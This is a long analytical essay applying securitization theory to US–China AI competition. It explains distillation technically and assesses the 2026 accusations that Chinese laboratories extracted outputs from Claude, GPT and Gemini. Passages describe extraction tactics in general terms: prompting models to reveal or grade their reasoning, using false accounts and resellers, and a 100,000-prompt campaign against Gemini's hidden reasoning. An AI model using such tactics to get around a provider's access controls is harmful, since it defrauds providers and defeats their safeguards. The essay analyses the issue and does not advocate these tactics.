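# Securitization of AI competition and its consequences for safety governance

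## What does it mean to turn an issue into a security matter?

In international relations, securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. (In finance, the word means pooling loans and other assets into securities that can be sold.) Migration, terrorism and epidemics have all been securitized in some form, and in 2018 President Donald Trump invoked national security to justify tariffs on imported steel and aluminium. Artificial intelligence is a recent case. In 2025 and 2026 American companies and officials presented two disputes as national security matters, one over distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, and the other over who may use the strongest models at all. How governments settle these disputes affects safety governance, meaning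 the laws, standards, institutions and company commitments intended to keep AI from causing serious harm.

The term "securitization" comes from Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist who, with the British scholar Barry Buzan, led the group of researchers now called the Copenhagen School. Security scholars in the 1980s had mostly argued about whether security covered only military threats or also pollution, poverty and migration. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver asked what makes something a security problem. He answered that "security" is a speech act, an utterance that does something, like promising, betting or naming a ship. A state official who calls a development a security matter claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it. The claim is powerful because it puts the issue ahead of every other political question, all of which would become pointless if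 the state lost its sovereignty.

Wæver concluded that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so", and that rulers can easily use this power for their own ends. He also objected to critics who answer that a security claim is "really" a class interest, because this assumes there is a true security to measure the claim against. He wanted people to ask whether an issue should be treated as a security matter at all, since even a real danger may be better handled by ordinary politics.

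### Moves and successes

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a general framework in *Security* (1998), and most later writers use its vocabulary. A securitizing actor, usually a government or someone with standing in public life, declares that a referent object faces an existential threat. The referent object is the thing that needs protection, which may be a state, an economy or humanity. The actor addresses an audience whose acceptance it needs, such as legislators, agencies or the public. If the audience accepts the declaration, the actor can take extraordinary measures, which are actions that normal rules would not allow. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) includes the audience in its definition because the audience's acceptance makes the emergency measures legitimate.

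Declaring an issue a security threat is only a securitizing move. Many such moves fail, and many others win agreement but lead to no action. The political scientist Rita Floyd, in E-International Relations' *Interview*, calls the latter "merely" rhetorical securitizations, in which someone articulates a threat and the audience consents, mostly in silence, but nobody changes what they do. In a full securitization, the actor, or someone under the actor's power, then behaves differently.

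The Copenhagen School also named three conditions that help a move succeed. The claim follows the familiar pattern of a mortal danger, a point of no return and a way out; the speaker holds a position of authority; and the alleged threat resembles things that people already fear. Stritzel (2007) found this framework vague and in places inconsistent, in particular about how much success depends on the words and how much on the speaker's position.

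### Why the economy is the hard case

The 1998 framework sorted security into five sectors: military, political, societal, environmental and economic. Buzan and his co-authors, who created it, were least sure about the economic sector. *Evidence of securitization in the economic sector of security in Europe?* (Floyd, 2019) reviews their reasons. They wrote that "insecurity is a basic feature of life in a market economy". Firms are supposed to be able to fail, so a company in trouble seldom has a legitimate claim to survival. They made an exception for companies whose collapse would bring down the wider system, as the failure of a major bank might. They were almost as strict about states, and counted an economic threat as existential only when it endangered access to outside supply.

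Their second doubt bears directly on AI. Much of what people call economic security concerns another kind of survival, such as military survival when a poor country can no longer pay for its army. By this standard, a company that loses customers to a cheaper imitator has suffered only a commercial loss. To make a security case, it has to show that its loss endangers something larger, such as a country's military position or public safety.

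Floyd thinks the Copenhagen School contradicted itself here, because if security is whatever an actor and an audience agree to treat as security, theorists have no grounds for ruling out a firm or a trade balance. She tests this on Russia's pressure on Ukraine in 2013, when Ukraine was about to sign an association agreement with the European Union. Russia held up Ukrainian trucks with strict customs checks and banned some Ukrainian products, and the gas company Gazprom threatened to call in old debts. Sergei Glazyev, an adviser to President Vladimir Putin, called signing a "suicidal step" for Ukraine, and Putin called it "a major threat" to the Russian economy.

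Whether this was a successful securitization depends on the test. The case fails Mark Salter's test, which requires new powers for the executive, because Russia's government gained none. It also fails Sarah Léonard's, which requires a policy new to that issue in that setting, because Russia had used gas and import bans against its neighbours before. It passes Floyd's own test, which requires only that the actor changed its behaviour and justified the change by pointing back to the security claim.

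Floyd acknowledges a drawback to setting the bar this low. Security measures no longer have to be harsher or more lawless than political ones, and Wæver has worried that analysts will then be unable to distinguish securitization from everyday politics. Floyd relies on the causal link between claim and action to preserve the distinction. The disagreement matters for trade policy, where governments often act under existing statutes. A new licensing rule would count as securitization for Floyd, might count for Léonard, and would probably be ordinary regulation to the Copenhagen School.

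### Audiences and routines

The Copenhagen School left open who has to be convinced that an issue is a security matter, and later scholars have complained about this ever since. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* quotes a warning from Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka that, without criteria for the audience, researchers will struggle to show that one explanation is better than another. Balzacq had already argued in 2005 that securitization works more like persuasion than like a promise or a christening, where saying the words performs the act. Speakers choose words to suit particular listeners, and the listeners' circumstances determine much of the outcome. For example, people are more likely to accept a warning about foreign equipment in the month after a large cyberattack.

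Paul Roe's 2008 study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq showed why "the audience" should be treated as more than one group. Agreeing that something is a security problem is different from agreeing to the extraordinary measure, and different people may have to give each kind of agreement. Tony Blair's government needed the House of Commons to vote for war. It also wanted the public's support, but could go ahead without it.

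The Paris School, a group of scholars around Didier Bigo, made another correction by studying police forces, border agencies and databases instead of speeches. Officials there can turn migrants into a security problem by screening them daily, without anyone declaring an emergency. So many case studies now fit this pattern that Philippe Bourbeau has proposed a "logic of routine" alongside the Copenhagen School's "logic of exception". Someone who looks only for dramatic announcements will miss the forms, screening procedures and licensing offices that also turn issues into security matters.

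### Threat, risk and normal politics

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of security talk, adapting a distinction that Mark Rhinard and colleagues had drawn for climate policy. In threat-based securitization, speakers describe direct harm to something valued, usually by an identifiable enemy. They call for defence and justify exceptional measures such as secrecy. In risk-based securitization, speakers describe conditions that could lead to harm. They call for better governance and more resilience, and justify precautions such as safety margins. In normal politics, people manage the issue as one among others and trade it off against other goods.

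Suppose a new AI model could help someone design a pathogen. An official who sees this as a threat wants to keep the model from an adversary. An official who sees it as a risk wants tests and safeguards before anyone gets the model. A legislator in normal politics asks what the tests cost and whether they are worth the delay.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, CNN and *The New York Times* to see which kind dominates in the United States. They tagged passages with thirty codes, then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. The code "security" appeared 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, compared with 383 for "threat" and 255 for "adversary".

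The totals combine texts from parts of the government that framed AI differently. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, "militarization" made up 10.67 percent of all codings and "regulation" 3.34 percent. Militarization's share was higher, at 43.7 percent, in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, by contrast, militarization made up 1.60 percent and regulation 20.32 percent. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, contained no security language of either kind.

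Part of this is unsurprising, since a national security commission can be expected to write about the military. The threat-based texts came mostly from Trump's first term, so the study also considers whether the president's party explains the split. It finds the evidence inconclusive because one of Trump's own orders, from 2020, leans towards risk. The study covers a small, hand-picked set of American texts from before the disputes of 2025 and 2026. Because it counts words, it is good evidence about securitizing moves but weak evidence about whether any audience accepted them.

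Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that most technical organisations outside government named humanity as the thing in danger. This is macrosecuritization, in which the referent object is larger than any one state. A threat-based example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, also raised existential risk in their statements, but they asked for research and an international governance regime. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an AI investment firm, instead named the "free world" as the object to protect and China as the rival in a widely read 2024 essay.

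National and global security claims can support the same policy. If Washington makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, it also keeps those models from terrorists. The claims can conflict when each state decides that its best protection is to get ahead of the others. In a 2023 dissertation that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on, Nathan Sears blames great-power rivalry for most past failures to securitize dangers to humanity as a whole, a pattern that matters for AI diplomacy.

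Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer to describe AI in terms of risk, and would eventually like it to be handled through conventional policymaking. They concede that talking about risk can make insecurity feel permanent.

### Leaving security, and entering it justly

Desecuritization means returning an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary politics, law or commerce. Wæver took the idea from Cold War Europe, where communist governments treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a danger to the state. West German leaders reasoned that making those governments feel safer would remove their excuse for repression. Wæver's slogan for this approach was "less security, more politics!" He also thought that the communist governments collapsed in 1989 when presenting things as dangers to the state stopped working, because nobody at the centre was willing to call for order in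 the final crisis.

Many scholars in the field share Wæver's preference for avoiding securitization. Floyd disagrees, arguing that emergency measures are sometimes right in a pandemic with a high death rate, and that people need a way to tell when such measures are justified. Her *Symposium introduction* sets out criteria for this, modelled on just war theory.

Five of these conditions determine when securitization may begin. There must be an objective existential threat, meaning one that is sufficiently likely to destroy the referent object or its essential character. The referent object must deserve protection, which for a political order means meeting its people's basic needs and respecting those of outsiders. The actor must sincerely intend to protect the object it has named. The expected good of securitization, counting only the removal of that threat, must outweigh the expected harm.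 Finally, securitization must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives, including ordinary politics.

Three more criteria govern how securitization is carried out. The measures must address only the threat, they must work while doing as little overall harm as possible, and those who carry them out must respect certain human rights. Once the threat has gone, the actors must end the measures, ideally in public, and should repair enough of the damage to prevent a relapse. If the securitization was unjust from the start, they must end it at once.

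Securitization is permissible when it meets the first five criteria. In *When is securitization morally required*, Floyd argues that it becomes a duty only when it is also the last resort.

The criterion of an objective threat distinguishes Floyd from the Copenhagen School, which holds that a securitization can succeed whether or not the danger exists. It is also the hardest of her criteria for an outsider to apply, because the agencies that make security claims often classify the evidence. Ian Loader, a criminologist who replied to Floyd in the same symposium, doubts that the people who most need the criteria would listen. Officials often deny that they are securitizing anything, and an emergency leaves no time to debate proportionality. Floyd accepts that no real securitization may ever have met her criteria.

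Mark Neocleous's *Against security* (2000) argues for dropping the concept of security altogether. Campaigners call poverty or the environment a security issue in the hope of getting it taken seriously, but Neocleous argues that this removes the issue from political argument and hands it to the state. The category also has no inherent limits. As early as 1947, the US National Security Act gave the new National Security Council the task of integrating domestic policy with foreign and military policy, and Britain's Security Service Act of 1989 gave the security service the task of safeguarding the nation's "economic well-being".

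This is persuasive as a warning about drift, which one would expect to be worst in trade disputes. But it is too strict as a rule for every case, because someone who refuses on principle to consider security claims cannot respond when one is true.

### A worked example: Huawei and 5G

Huawei, a Chinese company, is the world's largest maker of equipment for mobile networks. In the late 2010s it was competing with Nokia and Ericsson to build 5G networks in Europe and elsewhere. Huawei's low prices were a commercial problem for its rivals, but the US government argued that Huawei's equipment was a security threat.

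The securitizing actors were members of Congress and later the Trump administration. The House Intelligence Committee had warned against Huawei in 2012. The threat these actors described was that Beijing could order Huawei to spy through foreign networks or shut them down; a 2017 Chinese law obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. The referent object was the security of the United States and its allies, so the actors did not need to claim that Huawei's competitors Nokia and Ericsson had a right to survive.

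Congress was the first audience, and in 2018 it barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment. In May 2019 Trump declared a national emergency over foreign threats to communications technology, and the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply. The licence requirement is a form of export control, a legal limit on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. By any of the tests above, the move had succeeded at home.

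Allied governments were another audience, and Britain was a reluctant one. It had long treated Huawei as a risk to be managed. A special centre had examined the company's products since 2010, and in January 2020 the government decided to allow Huawei into the less sensitive parts of the 5G network, with a cap of 35 percent. Six months later it banned new purchases and ordered all Huawei equipment removed from 5G by 2027. Officials explained that new American chip restrictions would force Huawei to rebuild its supply chain, and that they could no longer vouch for the security of the resulting products. They did not announce that they had found a Chinese back door. The extraordinary measure taken by the United States had changed the facts on which Britain based its judgement.

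On Floyd's criteria, whether the restrictions on Huawei were justified depends on how likely the harm was and whether something milder, like the British inspections, would have been enough. Huawei denied that it had ever spied for Beijing. The British centre's oversight board reported serious flaws in the company's software in 2019, but Britain's cyber security agency did not attribute them to the Chinese state. However, a country lives with its network for many years, and waiting for proof of sabotage means waiting until the harm is done. Trump said a week after the listing that Huawei might form part of a trade deal with China, which makes it harder to argue that he met Floyd's test of sincerity. The restrictions nonetheless outlasted his first term, and from then on much of the work consisted of officials deciding licence applications one at a time, much as the Paris School would expect.

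### Terms for the AI disputes

Huawei sold equipment that an inspector could open, whereas AI companies mostly sell access to their models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, on their own servers. Customers send requests through an API (application programming interface), so the company can record the traffic and refuse customers it distrusts. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds, are public. The developer cannot recall such a model after release. Export controls apply to software and technology as well as goods, but governments find them easiest to enforce on physical goods that pass through a port. An API delivers a model's answers abroad in seconds, and an open-weight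 release reaches every country on the same day.

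## What is distillation, and what does a rival gain from it?

Distillation began as a way for a company to shrink its own models. A large neural network may be accurate but too slow and expensive to serve to millions of users. The Google paper *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) showed how to train a small network, now usually called the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher.

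### The 2015 method

An image classifier gives each possible label a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training gives the network only the correct label for each image. Hinton and his co-authors saw that a teacher's probabilities for the wrong labels are informative too. A teacher shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a much larger one than it gives "carrot". A student can learn from many such ratios which things resemble each other.

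These probabilities are usually too small to affect training. The researchers therefore divided the scores by a number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here *z* is the score for a label and *q* is its probability. Suppose the teacher scores the photograph 10 for "car", 4 for "garbage truck" and −2 for "carrot". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.75, 0.25 and 0.0006 percent. At a temperature of 4, they are 78.6, 17.5 and 3.9 percent, which gives the student much more to learn from.

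Training then adjusts the student to reduce a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = w\,T^2 L_{\text{soft}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{hard}}, \qquad L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

The soft loss is smallest when the student's probabilities *q* match the teacher's probabilities *p*, with both at the same high temperature. The hard loss is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, calculated at a temperature of 1. The factor *T*² offsets the effect of a higher temperature, which shrinks the soft loss's influence on training by about the same factor. The method generally worked best when the hard loss had a much smaller weight than the soft loss.

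In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then repeated this training with every 3 removed from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias against that label, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test.

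A language model can learn in the same way. Its labels are tokens, the words and pieces of words it can produce next. A developer who owns the teacher can compare its probabilities with the student's at every position in a text.

### What a rival can do through an API

A customer of a closed model receives only the text the model produces, not the full probabilities behind it. The 2015 method needs those probabilities, so it is impossible through an API. Nathan Lambert explains this in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects, in February 2026. Lambert, who builds open models at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), writes that what people now call distillation is mostly training on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote.

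The developer sends a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks, to the stronger model and stores the answers. It discards answers that fail some check, for example code that does not run. Then it trains its own model to predict the remaining answers token by token, just as the model would learn from human writing.

Worked reasoning is more useful than bare answers because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. Most American companies hide their models' full reasoning for this reason. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how rivals try to obtain it anyway by asking a model to write out its reasoning, improve someone else's, or explain how it grades an answer. A developer can also use the grades themselves, by rewarding its own model for attempts that the stronger model marks highly. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the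 Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that developers also use strong models to remove errors and duplicates from training data. Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell to customers in China, so Chinese developers who want these outputs often use resellers or accounts under false identities.

A developer can use another model's outputs at several stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the internet. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates a much smaller set of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems itself and receives a reward when it succeeds. Copied answers are most useful in supervised fine-tuning, or just before it.

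In 2026 many developers also use "distillation" for a technique that involves no rival. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from specialist models that their own makers had trained, each for one area such as mathematics or code. The student model writes an answer and the specialists, acting as teachers, grade every token, which requires access to the teachers' probabilities. The word "distillation" in a Chinese technical report is therefore not by itself evidence that anyone copied Claude or GPT.

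### How much text is 16 million exchanges?

In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, that is 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion. But it is a lot for fine-tuning. Lambert puts the fine-tuning set for Ai2's Olmo 3 at 20 billion tokens.

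DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges. On the same assumption, it collected 300 million tokens, which is 0.002 percent of the pretraining corpus and 1.5 percent of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

The assumption matters a great deal because an exchange can be a short reply or a long programming session. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for the three companies, nearly all of it from MiniMax and Moonshot. The table applies both his range and the lower figure. It also includes the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba, as reported in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington think tank.

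| Company | Exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 58 billion | 288 billion | 720 billion |

Lambert thinks the effect on DeepSeek's next model was negligible, since 150,000 samples are barely enough for a substantial experiment. CNAS instead stresses the total, writing that the extracted tokens, even divided among the three companies, exceed "by orders of magnitude" the roughly 6.4 billion tokens in the fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's R1 model. That claim is too strong, because an equal three-way split of Lambert's total would be about 8 to 21 times the R1 set, and DeepSeek's actual share would be smaller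 than the R1 set even at 25,000 tokens per exchange.

Token counts are a crude measure. They leave out campaigns that nobody detected and include exchanges in which Claude may have returned little more than a grade. Lambert also notes that researchers have often found that adding a particular teacher model's outputs makes a student model worse.

### How much does it help?

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the fullest numerical estimate. It examines whether a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power could make up the difference. Several Chinese companies are in roughly this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI) combined.

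Epoch AI's main evidence is a family of small models that DeepSeek itself distilled from R1, using about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Judged by GPQA, distillation reduced the pretraining computation needed several-fold. The reduction was far larger when judged by a mathematics test, so Epoch AI is wary of relying on any single benchmark. Ai2's Olmo 3 provides a broader check, because it beat comparable open models on a range of tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of how Olmo 3 was trained, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation saved. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power needed several-fold, but probably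 not tenfold.

DeepSeek and Hugging Face both describe the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 as ordinary fine-tunes on text R1 generated, whereas Epoch AI treats them as having learned from R1's full probabilities over possible next tokens. Training on text makes the results more relevant to this dispute, because a rival could do the same through an API if it could see the model's reasoning. However, R1 displays its reasoning in full, and a rival working from a closed American model would usually have poorer material to train on.

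Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. In her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she said that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She said it cannot be used to steal a whole model because it supplies only training data. She warned against making policy on the assumption that Chinese progress depends solely on theft.

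Three American security agencies reached a much stronger conclusion in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, and as making it much faster and cheaper. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and don't measure how much any model improved. They also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 appeared in January 2025, months before either model was released, so the two could have helped only with later versions.

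#### Reinforcement learning

Much of the disagreement is about reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a large part of a strong model's ability. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, and copied answers cannot replace them. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mainly provides a "cold start", enough initial skill for the model to solve some problems and begin earning rewards. The hard work is then building varied practice problems and reliable ways to check answers. Even the cold start is optional, since DeepSeek successfully trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, although less efficiently.

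CNAS replies that the stages reinforce each other. A model with better fine-tuning can solve harder problems from the beginning of reinforcement learning and so learns more from it. Beren concedes that doing without copied data takes extra computation, which Chinese companies lack. Lambert similarly calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power, easier to obtain than tens of thousands of smuggled chips.

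Lambert's view has since moved further towards Beren's. In his Substack post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning grows, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on Moonshot's Kimi K3, but the three agencies say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3. Moonshot's training records could settle the point, but the company has not published them.

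#### Arguments from the gap

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steadiness of the lag since early 2025 suggests a cycle in which Chinese developers copy each new American model and release their own version a few months later. It adds that the American lead might be far larger without distillation. Epoch AI tentatively offers another possible reason for the steady lag, which is that the gap in computing power has not changed much either.

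SCSP regards the copying as a serious threat but acknowledges that a narrowing gap does not prove copying caused it to narrow. On its reading of Epoch AI's index of model ability, the gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date much of the copying to 2025, while the gap was growing. Copying may still have helped, because the gap might otherwise have grown more, so the gap is a poor measure of what copying achieved.

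CNAS argues partly from the behavior of Chinese companies, which it says would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not benefiting them. It also quotes a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts", and notes that China's industry for paying experts to write training data is less developed. This is good evidence that distillation is worth its cost, but weaker evidence that the companies could not do without it, since a cheap input can be worth buying even when substitutes exist. Beren and Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* both expect that a Chinese data industry would grow quickly if companies needed it. Interconnected predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for large technology companies with their own data.

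People on both sides have something at stake. Beren works at Zyphra, an American company that also distils from other models, and Lambert's models at Ai2 depend on distillation. The American companies that report the campaigns compete with those they accuse. The agencies may have evidence they cannot publish.

Training a Chinese company's model twice, with and without the copied data, would show how much the company gains from distillation. CNAS points out that no outsider has the model or the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The public evidence so far suggests that distillation saves a meaningful amount of time and money, especially in fields where a company is weak, but it does not show that distillation is the core of Chinese AI. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, still single out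 distillation because its influence is plausibly significant and it may be easier to stop than other ways in which Chinese companies benefit from American technology.

How much a rival gains from distillation is also a separate question from whether the distilled model can match or surpass the original. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was at one time ahead of its larger Opus model, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus.

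### What the law offers

In commercial terms, the complaint is that a customer broke the supplier's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic generally forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, and Toner told the Senate that the Chinese companies' conduct was a contractual violation. A supplier can respond by closing accounts or suing for damages. To recover damages, it must identify who was behind an account, prove its losses from the copying, and collect from a company in China. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, so a developer who trains on Claude conversations that someone else posted online may never have accepted Anthropic's terms.

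Trade-secret law might reach further. Toner suggests that if distillation lets a company recreate a competitor's training data, a court could treat it as acquiring a secret by improper means. US federal law counts misrepresentation as improper but allows reverse engineering, so the supplier would have a stronger case if the rival had used false accounts. Answers that any paying customer can read are hard to describe as secret, so the model's hidden reasoning is a better candidate for protection.

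Copyright gives AI companies little protection against distillation. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, which rules out most raw model output. Copyright also protects particular wording, not skill at programming or mathematics. Finally, the companies assign any rights they have in an output to the customer under their standard terms.

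Criminal law may apply to how a rival gains access to a model. CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud or violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In December 2024 Microsoft brought a civil suit against a group that resold stolen access to OpenAI models for making sexual deepfakes, not for training a model. The defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain, which shows how widely such a network can spread.

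### Who else does it

Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the companies have largely not enforced their rules against building competing models. Academic researchers and small companies have distilled from closed models for years, and Toner says people in the field largely accept this when the researchers are not building a commercial competitor. At the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, a lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had distilled technology from OpenAI. Musk answered that AI companies generally distil one another, then said "Partly" when pressed for a yes.

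Ai2's Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed models. Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, whose developers usually allow it. Thinking Machines, an American company, used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investor Sequoia Capital. Thinking Machines could lawfully learn from Kimi but not from GPT or Claude. If the accusations against Moonshot are true, some of what it learned from Kimi may have originally come from Claude.

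It can be hard to say what counts as distillation. Lambert describes a developer who uses GPT to make training data for a small program that converts PDFs into clean text. The developer then runs millions of documents through the program and trains a new model on the results. It isn't obvious whether GPT was that model's teacher.

SCSP therefore treats authorisation as the test, and objects to systematic copying by deception. Lambert agrees that getting around a company's access controls is wrong, but would call it "jailbreaking" or "abuse" to avoid confusion with ordinary research. CNAS instead defines adversarial distillation as unauthorised extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary, or of companies under an adversary's jurisdiction. xAI could not commit it against OpenAI under that definition, whatever methods it used. OpenAI might suffer the same commercial injury from xAI as from a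 foreign adversary, so the definition rests on a claim about the injury to the United States.

### The charge of a double standard

When Anthropic made its accusations in February, many people online replied that AI companies had built their own models on other people's work without asking. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that five months earlier Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries, or around $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works. Anthropic also faced a separate case over scraping Reddit. China's commerce ministry took up the criticism in September, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use,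 and said that describing it as an attack revealed a double standard.

Beren adds that American companies "distil" from people, by paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that copied outputs replace expensive human labour. It is weak as an accusation, because the experts agree to the work.

The American companies reply that training on books is fair use, an exception in US copyright law for uses that turn a work into something sufficiently different. In June 2025 the judge in the authors' case agreed that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but held that this defence did not cover Anthropic's building of a library of pirated copies. The companies can add that Kimi competes with Claude in a way that an author's book does not, and that the Chinese laboratories must have known the rules because the false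 accounts were meant to avoid them.

This reply is effective against the claim that the two cases are identical. It is less convincing as an argument that Anthropic behaved better, because the authors' strongest complaint was also about how Anthropic obtained the material. Authors may also reasonably doubt that a chatbot never competes with a book. But the charge of hypocrisy does not excuse the Chinese companies, since a supplier's past conduct does not entitle its customers to lie about who they are. The authors sued and settled for money, whereas Anthropic used its February accusations to press for tighter export controls.

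## How did a dispute over copied outputs become a national security issue?

Anthropic's February accusations repeated a year-old charge, which began as a claim that one company had taken another's work. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and a week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. OpenAI told reporters it had seen signs that DeepSeek had violated its terms of use by training on its models' outputs. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said on Fox News that there was substantial evidence of this. Neither OpenAI nor Sacks published the evidence.

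At the same time, OpenAI was making a broader argument about which country would lead in AI, one it could have made even if DeepSeek had copied nothing. Its Fox Business opinion article, *DeepSeek is the newest front in the AI competition*, described a contest with the Chinese Communist Party over whether "democratic AI" would win. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and likened DeepSeek to Huawei because Beijing could order either company to do harm.

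### Two accounts on one day

OpenAI combined the two arguments in a letter to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, OpenAI also listed other national security risks arising from DeepSeek's progress. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since soon after R1 appeared. The committee had already concluded in an April 2025 report that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation. It could hold hearings and write laws, though it had no power to close accounts or award damages.

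The language hardened from free-riding to stealing a day later, when the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, summarised the letter in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

Google described similar conduct on the same day as OpenAI, but as a commercial wrong. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) called it intellectual property theft by private companies and researchers around the world, and a shorter post (Google, 2026) called it "a type of corporate espionage". The group reported seeing no direct attacks on frontier models by government hackers in 2025. Its main example was a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy it in languages other than English. Google said its systems spotted the campaign in real time and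 protected the reasoning. It said the practice endangered model developers and providers, not ordinary users, and advised other providers to watch their API traffic.

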